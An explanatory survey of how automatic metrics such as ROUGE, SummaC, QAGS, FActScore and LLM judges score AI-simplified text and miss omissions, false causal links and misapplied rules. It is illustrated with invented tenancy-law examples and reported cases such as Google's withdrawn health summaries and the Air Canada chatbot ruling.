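# Why factual-accuracy metrics miss reasoning failures in AI-simplified text, and how error taxonomies try to catch them

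## What simplification does and how it can go wrong

Text simplification means rewriting a text so that a less expert reader can understand it. That reader may be a child, a language learner, someone with dyslexia, or an adult reading a lease or a medical paper outside their field. Computer scientists have worked on automating the task since the 1990s. Early programs followed hand-written rules, mostly for splitting and reordering sentences. Later ones treated the task as translation from complex to simple English. Large language models, which generate text by continuing the text they are given, now simplify text on request. In May 2025 Google added a "Simplify" feature for web pages to its iPhone app (Ardila and Kakarmath, *Making complex text understandable*, 2025).

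Simplified text can help people understand difficult material. *LLM-based Text Simplification and its Effect on User Comprehension and Cognitive Load* (Guidroz, Ardila and colleagues, 2025) randomly assigned 4,563 people to read difficult passages in the original, in a version simplified by Google's Gemini model, or in both. The participants then answered multiple-choice questions. Readers of the simplified text answered 48.2% correctly, compared with 44.3% for readers of the original. The gain was 14.6 percentage points on biomedical papers and 3.5 on legal texts. But with only two questions per passage, the test could hardly show whether the simplified versions kept every condition and exception in the original.

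### Cutting, rewording, explaining

Gooding (2022), in *On the Ethical Considerations of Text Simplification*, discusses a long newspaper sentence that an editor simplified by hand. In the original, some philatelists complain that the committee choosing new stamps favours pop celebrities and fictional characters over historical figures. The editor split the sentence into three, changed "celebrities" to "stars", dropped a mention of the postmaster general, and added in brackets that philatelists are stamp collectors. Gooding sorts such changes into syntactic (grammar), lexical (words) and conceptual (ideas) simplification.

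By splitting the sentence, the editor also turned part of an allegation into a statement of fact, a change that is easy to overlook. The original attributes every claim to the philatelists, but the middle sentence of the simplified version states outright that cultural sites and historical figures now appear less often.

A language model makes the same kinds of edit. It deletes words, clauses or whole sentences. It also rewords, and *rewording* can become *generalization*, the replacement of a concept with a broader one, as when "ibuprofen" becomes "a painkiller". (*Dancing Between Success and Failure* (2023), a scheme for labelling individual edits, instead uses "generalization" for the deletion of unneeded or complicated ideas.) A model also adds explanation, which researchers call *elaboration*. *Med-EASi* (2023), a dataset of simplified medical texts, separates elaboration from simple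 replacement because an elaboration usually keeps the hard term beside its explanation instead of removing it.

Finally, a model can invent an example. Le (2026), in *From Benchmarking to Reasoning*, gave four models articles of Vietnamese law and asked for an explanation in simple terms and a practical example. The people and events in such an example are not in the law and are not supposed to be. Le found that the models struggled more with the examples than with the explanations.

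Summarizing overlaps with simplification but has a different aim. A summary must be shorter than its source, and readers expect it to leave things out. A simplified text must be easier to understand than its source but may well be longer, as Gooding and *A Survey on Text Simplification* (2020) both note about texts with added explanations. Ardila and Kakarmath draw the line more strictly. They say that summarization tolerates lost information and explanation often adds information, whereas they aim for "minimally-lossy" rewriting that keeps the meaning, detail and nuance of the original. Most practical uses are looser. A person who asks a chatbot to explain a law usually wants some cutting, some explaining and perhaps a story.

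Deleting or adding information is not in itself an error. *Resource for Error Analysis in Text Simplification* (Vendeville, Ermakova and De Loor, 2025) describes simplification as removing unimportant information and adding important information, such as a definition the source assumes readers know. Which information is important depends on the reader. A technical detail in a scientific paper may be unnecessary for a language learner but crucial for a non-expert who wants to understand the finding. *Elaborative Simplification* (2020) cites research from 1994 in which language learners and other readers benefited from inserted explanations.

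Models do not yet balance deletion and elaboration as human editors do. Wu, Arase and Nagata (2025), in *Edit Policy-Aligned Text Simplification*, used a classifier to count types of edit in simplified documents. In a set of news articles rewritten by professionals, 48.2% of the edits were deletions and 16.9% were elaborations. When Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, had only a plain instruction, 72.4% of its edits were deletions. GPT-5 came closer, with about 55% deletions and 13% elaborations, but it explained different things. Only about 6% of its elaborations matched one by the human editor, even under a lenient test of overlap. That figure exaggerates the gap, since Wu and colleagues compared each output with a single human version, and two good editors would not explain exactly the same terms. Their explanation is still plausible. To elaborate well, a writer has to infer what a particular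 reader doesn't know, and the source text doesn't contain that information.

The same holds for deletion, where a bad guess can have serious consequences. Gooding cites a 2019 study by Shardlow and Nawaz in which fully automated systems omitted 30% of the critical information in clinical texts. *JUDGEBERT* (2025), on simplifying legal sentences, gives the example of a clause that loses its maximum coverage amount. Deleting only a few words can change the meaning. *Evaluating Factuality in Text Simplification* (2022) reports a case from a standard training corpus in which a licence lets the reader add short cover texts to a list "in the Modified Version" of a document. The simplified sentence omits those four words, so it also permits additions to the unmodified version, which the original implicitly forbids.

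Readers do not always see such losses as defects. In *A Human-in-the-Loop Corpus for LLM-Based Simplification of Scientific Summaries* (2026), science and engineering readers generally preferred a GPT model's simplified summaries to the expert-written originals for ease of understanding, though they pointed out places where the summaries had lost technical precision.

### Faithful, factual, entailed

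Researchers judge a rewritten text by its *faithfulness*, which is whether it says only what its source supports, and its *factuality*, which is whether it is true of the world, regardless of the source. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) notes that some researchers take the source itself as the "fact", which makes the two terms equivalent. The survey keeps them separate, following *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020).

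A simplified text can be faithful to its source and still be false. For example, if a passage states that water has a smell, a summary that repeats the claim is faithful to it. Similarly, an accurate plain-language version of a retracted paper repeats the paper's errors. Models seldom detect this unaided. Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, gave three models the titles and abstracts of 161 prominent retracted articles, without internet access. In more than 80% of cases, the models answered that the article had not been retracted.

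A text can also be true but unfaithful to its source. Maynez and colleagues discuss a BBC article about Zac Goldsmith's campaign to become mayor of London. The article never gives the year of the election, yet one model's summary correctly referred to the "2016 London mayoral election".

*Hallucination* usually means content that is false or that the source does not support, but its definition varies between studies. *FaithBench* (2024), a test set for summaries, notes both senses and defines it by the source, so "water is odorless" is a hallucination if the passage says that water smells. Maynez and colleagues count any span that the document does not support, except paraphrases and whatever a reader can infer from the document. Vendeville and colleagues define "faithfulness hallucination" more narrowly, as content that contradicts the source, and put irrelevant additions in a separate category.

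The difference between faithfulness and factual correctness matters for simplification because the explanations a simplifier adds are often true. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues, 2026) formally defines both criteria for answers to quiz-like questions. Under the faithfulness criterion, an answer is a hallucination if it contains any claim that the reference answer does not support. Under the factual-correctness criterion, it is a hallucination only if a claim contradicts the reference or is a specific falsehood. A correct answer with a true extra detail is therefore a hallucination under the first criterion but not the second, and the same applies to a simplification that adds accurate background.

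"Support" itself needs a definition, and the standard one is *entailment*. A source entails a statement if the statement must be true whenever the source is. An invented rule of tenancy law, not taken from any real statute, shows how strict this is:

> A tenant may end the lease early if the landlord has not repaired a serious defect within 30 days of written notice, unless the tenant caused the defect.

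Under the rule, a tenant may leave early if they did not cause a serious defect, reported it in writing and have waited more than 30 days for the repair. A casual reader may take this "if" to mean "only if" without noticing, but the rule does not exclude other ways out of the lease, since another clause may offer them.

Ding, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness*, use entailment to label the sentences of a summary. A sentence is supported if the document entails it and contradicting if the document entails its negation. If the document entails neither, the sentence is "Out-Dependent" when the document and outside knowledge together entail it, and fabricated when they do not. Their example of an Out-Dependent sentence says that a golfer won the Masters Tournament six times, where the article mentions only that he collected his sixth green jacket. The sentence follows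 for anyone who knows that Masters champions receive a green jacket.

This scheme does not count knowledge of the language as outside knowledge, so explaining "philatelists" as "stamp collectors" would be supported, whereas a sentence on why collectors care about stamp committees would at best be Out-Dependent. Ding and colleagues labelled 2,044 summary sentences. Averaged across models, about 9% were Out-Dependent, and about 6% of GPT-5's sentences were hallucinations. Simplification invites background knowledge more openly than summarization does, so it probably produces a higher share of borderline sentences.

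### Reasoning failures

A text can go wrong without any invented facts. *Extractive is not Faithful* (2022) shows that even summaries made entirely of sentences copied from the source can mislead, for instance when the word "that" lands next to a different sentence and so refers to the wrong thing, or when the selection is one-sided. Here, a *reasoning failure* means an error in how a text connects, limits or applies statements. Le explicitly distinguishes errors such as oversimplified rules and misapplied principles from the fabricated facts that earlier lists of legal errors concentrated on.

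Three possible outputs for the tenancy rule, invented like the rule itself, show the main forms.

> Output A: "If your landlord does not fix a serious defect within 30 days, you can end your lease early."

Output A omits the requirement for written notice and the exception for tenants who caused the defect. A tenant who complained by telephone and moved out a month later could still owe rent for the rest of the lease.

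> Output B restates the rule and adds: "So landlords must repair every defect within 30 days."

Output B's conclusion does not follow from the rule, which lets some tenants end the lease but does not require anyone to repair anything, let alone minor damage or damage the tenant caused. A tenant who believed Output B might withhold rent over a dripping tap and fall into arrears with no defence.

> Output C restates the rule in full and adds: "Lan broke her own boiler, wrote to the landlord and waited 31 days. She can now end her lease."

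Output C misapplies the rule. Lan caused the defect, so the exception covers her. A reader in the same position would recognize their situation in the story and could break a lease that still binds them.

All three outputs are unfaithful if the test is entailment. *Averaging Bias* (2026) uses an equally strict test, instructing an automatic evaluator to treat a summary sentence as unfaithful if it "makes unsupported inferences". But the errors are hard to see from the facts alone. Everything in Output A has a counterpart in the rule. The added sentence in Output B might be true if another statute required landlords to make repairs, and the error would then be the word "So", which presents the sentence as a consequence of this rule. Output C states the rule completely and correctly, and inventing Lan, her boiler and her 31 days is legitimate because an example needs a character and some events.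 Only the last sentence is wrong, because of how it relates to the other two. A score that checks statements one at a time can easily miss such errors.

The readers most exposed to these errors are the ones the simplified text is written for. A lawyer would notice the missing exception in Output A but wouldn't need a simplified version. Le describes fluent text with subtle errors of interpretation as an "illusion of competence" that is especially risky for lay readers. *Evaluating Factuality in Text Simplification* goes further, saying that readable medical information with factual errors is probably worse than no access at all. That seems too strong as a general claim, given the gains in comprehension that Guidroz and colleagues measured, but it is reasonable where a single condition determines what the reader should do.

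Dropped conditions have already caused problems in public use. In January 2026, after a Guardian investigation, Google withdrew some of the AI-written answers that appear above its search results. According to Business Standard's *Google removes some AI health summaries after wrong advice sparks alarm*, searches for the normal range of liver blood tests had returned numerical ranges without explaining that the values depend on age, sex, ethnicity, medication and existing illness. Patients with abnormal results could have thought they were healthy. Google removed the answers only for specific flagged phrases, as Android Authority reported in *Google removes AI Overviews results that gave 'alarming' medical advice* (2026).

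Air Canada's website chatbot misstated a condition of the airline's bereavement fare, and a Canadian traveller lost money as a result. Jake Moffatt booked a flight after a grandmother's death, relying on the chatbot's reply that passengers could claim the reduced fare after travelling. Air Canada's policy did not allow this, and the airline refused the claim. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the Civil Resolution Tribunal found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to keep the chatbot accurate and awarded $650.88 in damages, CTV News reported. The chatbot's reply had included a link to the correct policy, according to Out-Law News.

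## How factual-accuracy metrics score a simplified text

Checking generated text by hand is slow and expensive. For *FActScore*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) paid freelancers to compare short machine-written biographies with Wikipedia, at about $4 per biography. Anyone who simplifies thousands of documents therefore usually uses automatic metrics, which are programs that compare the simplified text with another text and return a number.

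Some metrics compare the output with a *reference*, a human-written version, while others compare it with the source. Papers from 2026 often report both kinds. In *Abstracts or full text?*, Evgin, Karadeniz and Yıldız (2026) had two small models write lay summaries of biomedical articles and scored them on eleven metrics. Four measured similarity to a human-written summary, four measured reading ease and three measured consistency with the source. They then combined the results into one score. *Enhancing Accessibility of Medical Texts through Large Language Model-Driven Plain Language Adaptation* (2026) uses a very similar list. All of these metrics date from before 2025, so their history also describes much of current practice.

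### Word overlap and embedding similarity

ROUGE (2004) counts the *n-grams* (runs of n consecutive words) that an output shares with a reference. *Precision* is the share of the output's n-grams that occur in the reference. *Recall* is the share of the reference's n-grams that occur in the output. *F1* is the harmonic mean of the two, so it is low if either is low. BLEU, an older metric from machine translation, uses precision. METEOR matches synonyms and words with the same stem as well as exact words.

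Suppose an editor has simplified the tenancy rule like this:

> You can end your lease early if your landlord does not fix a serious defect within 30 days of your written notice, unless you caused the defect.

Output A was "If your landlord does not fix a serious defect within 30 days, you can end your lease early." All 18 of its words occur in the reference, so its precision on single words is 1.0. The reference has 27 words, which makes recall 18/27, or 0.67, and F1 0.80. Now take a complete version in different words:

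> Report a major fault to your landlord in writing. If it is still there 30 days later, you may leave before the lease ends, but not when you caused the fault.

This version keeps the written notice and the exception, and its F1 is only 0.41. (These figures, like all the scores for Output A below, are illustrative.)

Wang, Cho and Lewis (2020) pointed out in *Asking and Answering Questions to Evaluate the Factual Consistency of Summaries* that an n-gram metric gives every word the same weight. Adding "not" to "I am writing my paper in Vancouver" reverses the meaning but leaves nearly all the n-grams in place.

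*BERTScore* (2019) matches words more flexibly. A language model called BERT turns each word of both texts into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that depends on the word and its context. Words used in similar ways get similar embeddings. For precision, the program finds the most similar reference word for each output word and averages the similarities. For recall, it finds the most similar output word for each reference word and does the same. The reworded version above would score much higher under this method. Output A would still score high, perhaps 0.93, because most of its words match the reference exactly and the missing words lower only the recall half of the score.

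Neither approach tracks accuracy well. Wang and colleagues correlated several metrics with human judgments of whether machine-written news summaries agreed with their articles, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. On one set of summaries, the correlation was 0.18 for ROUGE on word pairs and 0.28 for BERTScore. On a second set, with much freer wording, the correlations were 0.09 and 0.03. *Lessons from the TREC Plain Language Adaptation of Biomedical Abstracts (PLABA) track* (2025) reports a similar result for plain-language medical text. In that shared task, n-gram metrics generally correlated poorly with human judgments of simplicity and accuracy. SARI, a simplification metric that rewards suitable additions and deletions, was among the worst.

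These metrics take little compute and show whether an output resembles what an editor wrote. Unlike some later metrics, their recall component falls when material is missing. But Output A would still score 0.67 if the nine missing words had been a polite phrase instead of a legal exception.

### Entailment classifiers

Later metrics compared the output directly with the source instead of with a reference. An *entailment classifier* estimates the probability that one text entails another, contradicts it or does neither. FactCC, from 2020, is a classifier trained on artificial examples generated by rules. Some rules paraphrased sentences to make consistent examples, and others altered them, for instance by negating them, to make inconsistent ones.

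Off-the-shelf entailment classifiers at first did little better than guessing, detecting inconsistent summaries with 52% accuracy in one test. *SummaC* (Laban, Schnabel and colleagues, 2021) attributes this to length, because the classifiers had been trained on pairs of single sentences but were being given whole documents. It instead splits both texts into sentences and runs the classifier on every pair of source and summary sentences. It scores each summary sentence by its highest entailment probability against any source sentence, then averages these scores over the summary. In the paper's worked example, three summary sentences score 0.98, 0.99 and 0.04, which average 0.67, and the sentence that scores 0.04 is indeed unsupported. When the same classifier was given the whole document and the whole summary at once, it put the probability of entailment at 0.91.

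A second version of SummaC, which replaces the maximum with a small trained layer, reached 74.4% balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on consistent summaries and its accuracy on inconsistent ones. AlignScore (2023) uses the same approach with a model trained on data from seven language tasks. According to *Less is More for Improving Automatic Evaluation of Factual Consistency* (2024), AlignScore compares each output sentence with source passages of about 350 tokens (words or parts of words), keeps the best score for each sentence and averages those scores.

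This family of metrics is good at finding outright contradictions and sentences with no basis in the source. It could also catch Output A. The rule does not entail Output A, so a classifier that applied the definition of entailment strictly might return 0.10, but one that relied more on the shared wording might return 0.85. Published accuracy figures suggest that such mistakes are common. *FIZZ* (Yang, Yoon and colleagues, 2024) reports balanced accuracies of 60.2% for the simpler SummaC and 66.1% for AlignScore on a later benchmark of news summaries, where guessing gives 50%. Its own method, which checks units smaller than a sentence and takes the lowest score instead of the average, reached 71.0%.

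### Questions and answers

Another way to compare two texts is to ask both of them the same questions. Wang and colleagues built QAGS on this idea, and other researchers published the similar FEQA in the same year. QAGS works in four steps:

1. A program picks out names and noun phrases in the summary as possible answers, and a model writes questions that they would answer.
2. The program filters the questions and keeps the 20 most probable.
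3. A second model answers each question twice, once from the summary and once from the source.
4. The program measures how many words each pair of answers shares and averages the results.

QAGS answers the same questions from the summary and from the article, then compares the answers. In one example, a summary of a rugby report has Kevin Sinfield scoring his first try of the season. The question "Who scored their first try of the season?" gets the answer "Kevin Sinfield" from the summary and "Joel Moon" from the article, and the mismatch shows which detail is wrong. The summarizer had apparently joined parts of two sentences. ROUGE would hardly register the error, because both names are in the article. On news summaries, QAGS reached a correlation of 0.55 with human judgments, compared with 0.18 for ROUGE on word pairs. *The Factual Inconsistency Problem in Abstractive Text Summarization*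 (2021) notes that the method requires a lot of computation.

Output A would probably get a full score. Four natural questions are who has to make the repair, what kind of defect counts, how long the repair may take and what the tenant can end. The rule and Output A give the same answers: the landlord, a serious defect, 30 days and the lease. The questions come from Output A, which doesn't mention written notice, so none of them covers it.

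Generating the questions from the source instead changes the score. "What form must the notice take?" and "What if the tenant caused the defect?" have answers in the rule but not in Output A, so Output A would contain answers to four of the six questions and score 0.67. Some researchers have built metrics this way, and QuestEval (2021) generates questions from both the source and the output. Many later metrics still start from the output.

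### Splitting a text into atomic facts

A sentence can be partly right. Min and colleagues found that 40% of the sentences in ChatGPT's biographies mixed supported and unsupported information, so a verdict on the whole sentence is either too harsh or too kind. FActScore therefore splits the text into *atomic facts*, short statements that carry one piece of information each, and checks each one against a chosen body of knowledge. This is the *decompose-then-verify* approach. The score for one text is a simple fraction:

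> FActScore = supported atomic facts ÷ all atomic facts in the text

A model's FActScore is the average of this fraction over the prompts it answered. In the 2023 tests, InstructGPT scored 42.5%, ChatGPT 58.3% and the search-based PerplexityAI 71.5%.

The definition assumes that whether the knowledge source supports a fact is beyond debate, that all facts count equally, and that the pieces of information in the source do not conflict or overlap. Min and colleagues chose biographies and Wikipedia because these meet the assumptions reasonably well. Laws and medical findings meet them less well. *FactReasoner* (Marinescu, Bhattacharjya and colleagues, 2025) removes the third assumption by calculating the probability of each fact from all the passages that support or contradict it. In the paper's example, a fact with one supporting and one contradicting passage has a probability of 0.32, which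 rises to 0.59 when a further passage contradicts the contradicting one.

For Output A, a model might produce these atomic facts:

- The rule concerns serious defects.
- The landlord is the one who makes the repair.
- The time allowed for the repair is 30 days.
- A tenant can end the lease early.

The rule supports all four facts, at least on an ordinary reading, so the FActScore is 4/4, or 1.0. A different model might keep the whole conditional sentence as one fact, which a strict checker would reject, giving a score of 0/1. The score can therefore depend on how the text is split, and checking a rule in separate pieces tends to lose the links between them.

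FActScore works best on details that a reader can look up. Min and colleagues examined 30 unsupported facts from PerplexityAI, and a third of them contradicted a single Wikipedia sentence on a word such as a date, number or name. For instance, PerplexityAI gave 2023 as the year the fighter Glover Teixeira became an American citizen, but the correct year is 2020. Such errors matter in simplification too. If Output A had contained "60 days", one of its four facts would have failed, the score would have dropped to 0.75, and the list of facts would have shown where the problem was. The automatic version, in which a language model does the splitting and checking, also works well for ranking models. With the best setup for each model, its estimates were within two percentage points of the human score, although it made more mistakes on individual facts.

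Later versions mostly changed which claims to extract. SAFE (2024) checks claims with Google Search and adds steps to replace vague references and discard irrelevant claims. Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024) found that SAFE still extracted things nobody could or should check, such as "3.2 is a number" and "My grandpa assembled a TV". Their metric, VeriScore, extracts only verifiable claims, each describing one event or state with the details needed to identify it, such as time and place. Human raters preferred its claims to SAFE's in 93% of comparisons. VeriScore skips advice, opinion and fiction, so much of an invented example like Lan's boiler story could go unchecked.

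VeriScore is still in use. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) uses a version built on GPT-5 as its main metric for a new method of training models to avoid errors.

The score also depends on what the facts are checked against. A checker that has only the tenancy rule measures faithfulness and rejects even an accurate definition of "serious defect". One that searches the web measures something closer to factuality. It would accept the definition, but it might also accept a true statement about some other country's tenancy law. When *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) rechecked biography claims against the person's own Wikipedia article, precision fell by about twenty points for methods that write long answers, and the ranking of the methods changed.

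### Language models as judges

An *LLM judge* is a large language model that receives the source and the output, with instructions to score or label the output. It needs no training data or separate steps, and its instructions can describe any kind of error. Early judges performed poorly: when Yang and colleagues tested four ways of prompting ChatGPT to spot inconsistent news summaries, balanced accuracy ranged from 54% to 60%.

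Judges are now much better, and in 2026 they often do the checking in decompose-then-verify pipelines. *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* (Jung, Diniz and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5.1 to split AI-written health conclusions into facts and the smaller GPT-5.4 mini to label them, then compared the labels with those of two experts. On whether a conclusion covered a given fact, the judge agreed with the experts 85% of the time, and the experts agreed with each other 83% of the time. On whether a stated fact had support, both figures were about 69%. The judge was therefore about as reliable as a second expert, though the experts themselves often disagreed about support.

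The result still depends on which model is the judge. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* reports that using a different judge to regrade short answers to TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, changed up to a third of the labels. The result also depends on the judge's instructions. A judge might give Output A 5 out of 5 when asked whether it contradicts the rule, since Output A never mentions notice or fault, but 2 when asked whether a tenant could follow it and still breach the lease.

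### Why precision cannot register an omission

Precision measures how much of what a text says is supported by the source, while recall measures how much of the important content the text includes. FActScore measures only precision, as Min and colleagues state. Both numbers in its fraction come from the output, so a fact that the output leaves out changes neither of them. Text that says less can even score higher. In the SummaC example, deleting the unsupported sentence raises the score from 0.67 to 0.985, which is reasonable, but a one-line "simplification" that said only that the rule concerns leases would score 1.0.

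Min and colleagues give a more realistic case, a short biography of Mary I of England in which every statement is accurate. The biography covers how she lost her place in the line of succession but not how she regained it and became queen, so a reader would wonder what happened in between.

A dropped condition can lower precision indirectly. Without the exception, Output A's claim is broader than the rule, so a strict checker that keeps the sentence whole will reject it. If Output A had not mentioned the tenant's right to leave, there would be no claim to reject.

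### Who decides what matters

Measuring recall requires a list of the claims a text should make or, more simply, a target number of claims. SAFE and VeriScore set a target K, usually the median number of claims that a group of models produced for the same kind of task, and define recall as the number of supported claims divided by K, capped at 1. Combining this with precision gives a score called *F1@K*. If K is 4, Output A's four supported facts give it perfect recall and a perfect F1@K even though it omits the notice and the exception, and any other four supported facts would score the same.

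The target also depends on which models are in the group. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* found that changing the group shifted F1@K by more than 0.1 for the same responses. Jafari, Allan and Iyyer (2026), in *Beyond Precision*, call such targets brittle, since models' behaviour cannot establish how much a good answer should contain.

Their alternative is a list of facts drawn from documents on the topic. A language model rates each fact from 1 to 5 for its relevance to the question and from 1 to 5 for how central it is to the topic. The two ratings are combined into a weight, and recall is the total weight of the covered facts divided by the total weight of all facts.

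Applied to the tenancy rule, the list might have five entries: the tenant may end the lease early, the defect must be serious, the landlord has had 30 days, the notice must be in writing, and the tenant must not have caused the defect. Output A covers the first three, so its plain recall is 0.60. Suppose the weights are 1 for the right to leave, 0.75 each for the serious defect and the 30 days, and 1 for the exception for defects the tenant caused. If the judge regards written notice as a formality and gives it 0.25, recall is 2.5/3.75, or 0.67. If the judge gives it full weight, recall for the same text is 2.5/4.5, or 0.56. The lower score better reflects how much the missing notice requirement matters to a tenant who complained only by telephone.

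A metric for simplified text that required every detail of the source would penalize good editing. Its designers therefore have to choose which details the reader needs, either in advance or by leaving the choice to a model.

Expert writing can sometimes determine which facts a text must include. Jung and colleagues took their required facts from the "Authors' Conclusions" sections of Cochrane reviews, which systematically assess the evidence on a medical question. These sections state what each review's authors considered most important, and recall is the share of those facts that the AI-written conclusion covers. With the reviews blocked from the search results, the best system had an F1 of only 0.337, but it had to research each question from scratch, which is much harder than simplifying a review.

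An expert's text can also contain facts that are not in the source. Dua, Wolff and colleagues (2026), in *Discharge Summary Generation Is Not Just Summarization*, compared AI-written hospital discharge summaries with physicians' summaries of the same 200 admissions. Only 18.8% of the physicians' facts had identifiable support in the clinical notes that the models received. Much of the rest may have come from decisions made at discharge, so low recall was partly inevitable. But Llama-3.3-70B, a general-purpose model, also missed 4,210 of the 6,301 facts that the notes did support. ROUGE, BERTScore and SummaC could not reliably distinguish these omissions from facts that were missing because the notes did not support them. The same problem arises when an editor's simplification includes an explanation from general knowledge.

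### Perfect precision with missing information

*Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (August 2026) shows how far the two measures can diverge, although it tested evidence extraction, not simplification. Four models each read 24 research papers on whether a virus related to one found in mice contributes to breast cancer, and filled in a long questionnaire about each paper. Three experts from a group of seven also filled in the questionnaire for each paper. For 75 free-text answers, the researchers merged the three expert responses into one reference answer and sorted by hand the ways each model's answer differed from it.

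| Model | Omissions | Hallucinations or distortions | Extra information that the paper supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68 | 0 | 51 |
| GPT-5 | 67 | 0 | 62 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 64 | 2 | 62 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 66 | 7 | 62 |

The two large models invented and distorted nothing in these answers, so a precision score would not have penalized them, but they omitted about as much as the two small models.

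The omission counts overstate the problem. The reference combined the answers of three experts who often emphasized different points, so any one of them would probably have left out some of it too. Most of the omissions were minor, and the models added many correct points that the experts had missed. The more serious omissions were in answers to questions about method. The models often failed to comment on the study's sample size or country, and they were less likely than the experts to mention possible errors in the paper. Readers need this information to judge how far to trust a finding.

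The zeros apply only to those 75 answers. Elsewhere in the questionnaire, the models had to point out contradictions within a paper. Gemini 2.5 Pro misread or invented one contradiction, and GPT-5 misread or invented two. A human evaluator had identified 13 contradictions, of which GPT-5 found one and Gemini 2.5 Pro found none. When the researchers gave GPT-5 only the relevant passages, it found 12.

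## Why separate checks and averaged scores hide errors

A precision score such as FActScore can mislead even about the claims a text includes, if it is read as the accuracy of the whole text. It checks claims separately, so it can miss something false that true statements imply when arranged a certain way. It also averages the results, so nine correct statements can keep the score high even if a tenth is wrong and does serious harm.

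### True statements in a false arrangement

Suppose an invented court judgment reports that a tenant stopped paying rent in March, that the landlord cut off the heating in April, and that the tenant moved out in May. A simplified version reads:

> The landlord cut off the heating. The tenant stopped paying rent and moved out.

The text contains three atomic facts, and the judgment supports all of them, so the FActScore is 1.0. But most readers will conclude that the tenant withheld the rent because the heating was off. According to the judgment, the tenant stopped paying before the heating went off. The false causal link comes entirely from the order of the sentences, which the list of facts doesn't record.

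A 2025 benchmark tests this weakness with 1,303 instances in which true events are reordered to imply a false story. It has four levels of difficulty, each distorting the causes more subtly than the last. Metrics are compared by AUROC, the probability that a metric ranks a randomly chosen good text above a randomly chosen bad one, where 0.5 is chance. FActScore reached about 0.50, so it could not distinguish deceptive texts from honest ones. The best LLM judge, GPT-4o mini, reached about 0.64.

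The benchmark's designers also built a metric that checks the order of events as well as individual facts, and it did better than the metrics that check facts alone. It would catch the false cause in the heating story. It would be less useful for the tenancy rule, whose parts are linked by "if" and "unless" rather than by time.

GPT-4o mini was a small model even in 2024, and a strong 2026 model that read both texts in full would probably do better. A better model would help FActScore much less, because FActScore checks one fact at a time and each fact in the heating story is true. *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (2026) describes how a feed made only of truthful fragments can also mislead an AI agent into a conclusion that the evidence does not support.

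A text can also be wrong because it attaches true facts to the wrong person, as Chiang and Lee (2024) had already shown in *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies*. They collected 500 names, each shared by several people on Wikipedia (4.6 on average), and had models write a biography for each name from five retrieved passages. One model wrote that Dick Hanley was born in 1936 and died in 1970. The birth year belongs to a swimmer of that name and the death year to an American football figure. Wikipedia supports both facts, so the paragraph's FActScore is 100%, although it describes a man who never existed.

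Their corrected metric, D-FActScore, first groups the facts that a reader without outside knowledge would take to be about the same individual. It then finds the one Wikipedia person who best matches each group and checks the whole group against that person's page only:

> D-FActScore = facts supported by the page matched to their group ÷ all atomic facts in the text

Three annotators applied both definitions to 100 biographies from each of three models.

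| Model | FActScore (%) | D-FActScore (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 98.3 | 92.1 |
| Tulu-v2-13b | 91.9 | 83.2 |
| Llama-13b-chat | 94.8 | 78.4 |

The correction changed the ranking. Llama came out ahead of Tulu on FActScore because it was good at copying sentences from the retrieved passages, but it was worse at keeping the people apart. An automatic version of the metric ranked the models in the same order as the annotators did but gave higher scores, including 86.4% for Llama.

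These are 2023 models, and current ones may well mix up people less often. Some fact-checkers now also receive instructions about the problem. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) has its checker reject a claim if the evidence shows that the claimed property belongs to someone else and a passage about the claim's own subject contradicts it. The same error can occur in simplified legal text. If a statute gives private and public tenants different rights, a summary could combine the deadline for one group with the exception for the other, and a checker could find support for each part somewhere in the statute.

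D-FActScore corrects only for mistaken identity. It would miss the error in Chiang and Lee's example, a sentence saying that Tokyo has about 14 million people because Mount Fuji is Japan's highest mountain. Both facts are true, but the second does not explain the first.

How a metric splits text determines whether it can check a word like "because". *EvoTrustRAG* (2026), which covers question answering from retrieved documents, uses a splitting prompt that preserves dates, quantities, negation and temporal scope but leaves out discourse markers and hedges. It would drop the "So" from Output B, and the false inference with it, before checking started.

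Other splitters put some of the links back. *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (2026) uses a small model to break each answer into claims, resolve pronouns and incomplete names, and then restore temporal, causal and comparative relations lost in the split. For the heating story, it might produce "The tenant stopped paying rent after the landlord cut off the heating", which a checker could reject. This works only if the model guesses the relation a reader would infer, because the text never states it. The listed relations also leave out conditions and exceptions.

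A text can also mislead by what it leaves out. Annotators for *AuditFraudBench* (2026) labelled passages from company filings as misleading even if no statement in them was explicitly false on its own. For example, a company might attribute its revenue growth to customer demand and omit that the growth depended on booking sales too early. The annotators could recognize such passages because they had evidence from enforcement cases. Omissions in a simplified text are easier to check because the source usually contains whatever the simplifier left out, but a metric that starts from the output's claims doesn't check for them.

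### One wrong claim among ten

Even a metric that checked every link between claims would still have to combine the results. Here is a leaflet about the tenancy rule, with one claim in each sentence:

> This rule lets tenants end a lease early. It covers serious defects. The landlord makes the repair. The tenant first gives the landlord notice. The notice is in writing. The landlord then has 30 days. The 30 days run from the notice. The rule does not apply if the landlord finishes the repair in time. No tenant has to leave. It makes no difference who caused the defect.

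The leaflet's first nine sentences agree with the rule, but the tenth contradicts the exception, so a tenant who broke the boiler and trusted the leaflet could move out and still owe the rent.

The *mean* of the ten results is 0.9, and FActScore and SummaC combine their checks by averaging in this way. The *minimum* is 0, which marks the whole text as unfaithful because one claim is unsupported. Taking the minimum follows from the definition of entailment, since a source entails a text only if it entails every part of it. Some recent fact-checkers apply the same rule. Under the prompt in *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?*, one refuted part refutes a compound claim, and *EvoTrustRAG* counts an answer as a failure if any of its claims is contradicted or unsupported.

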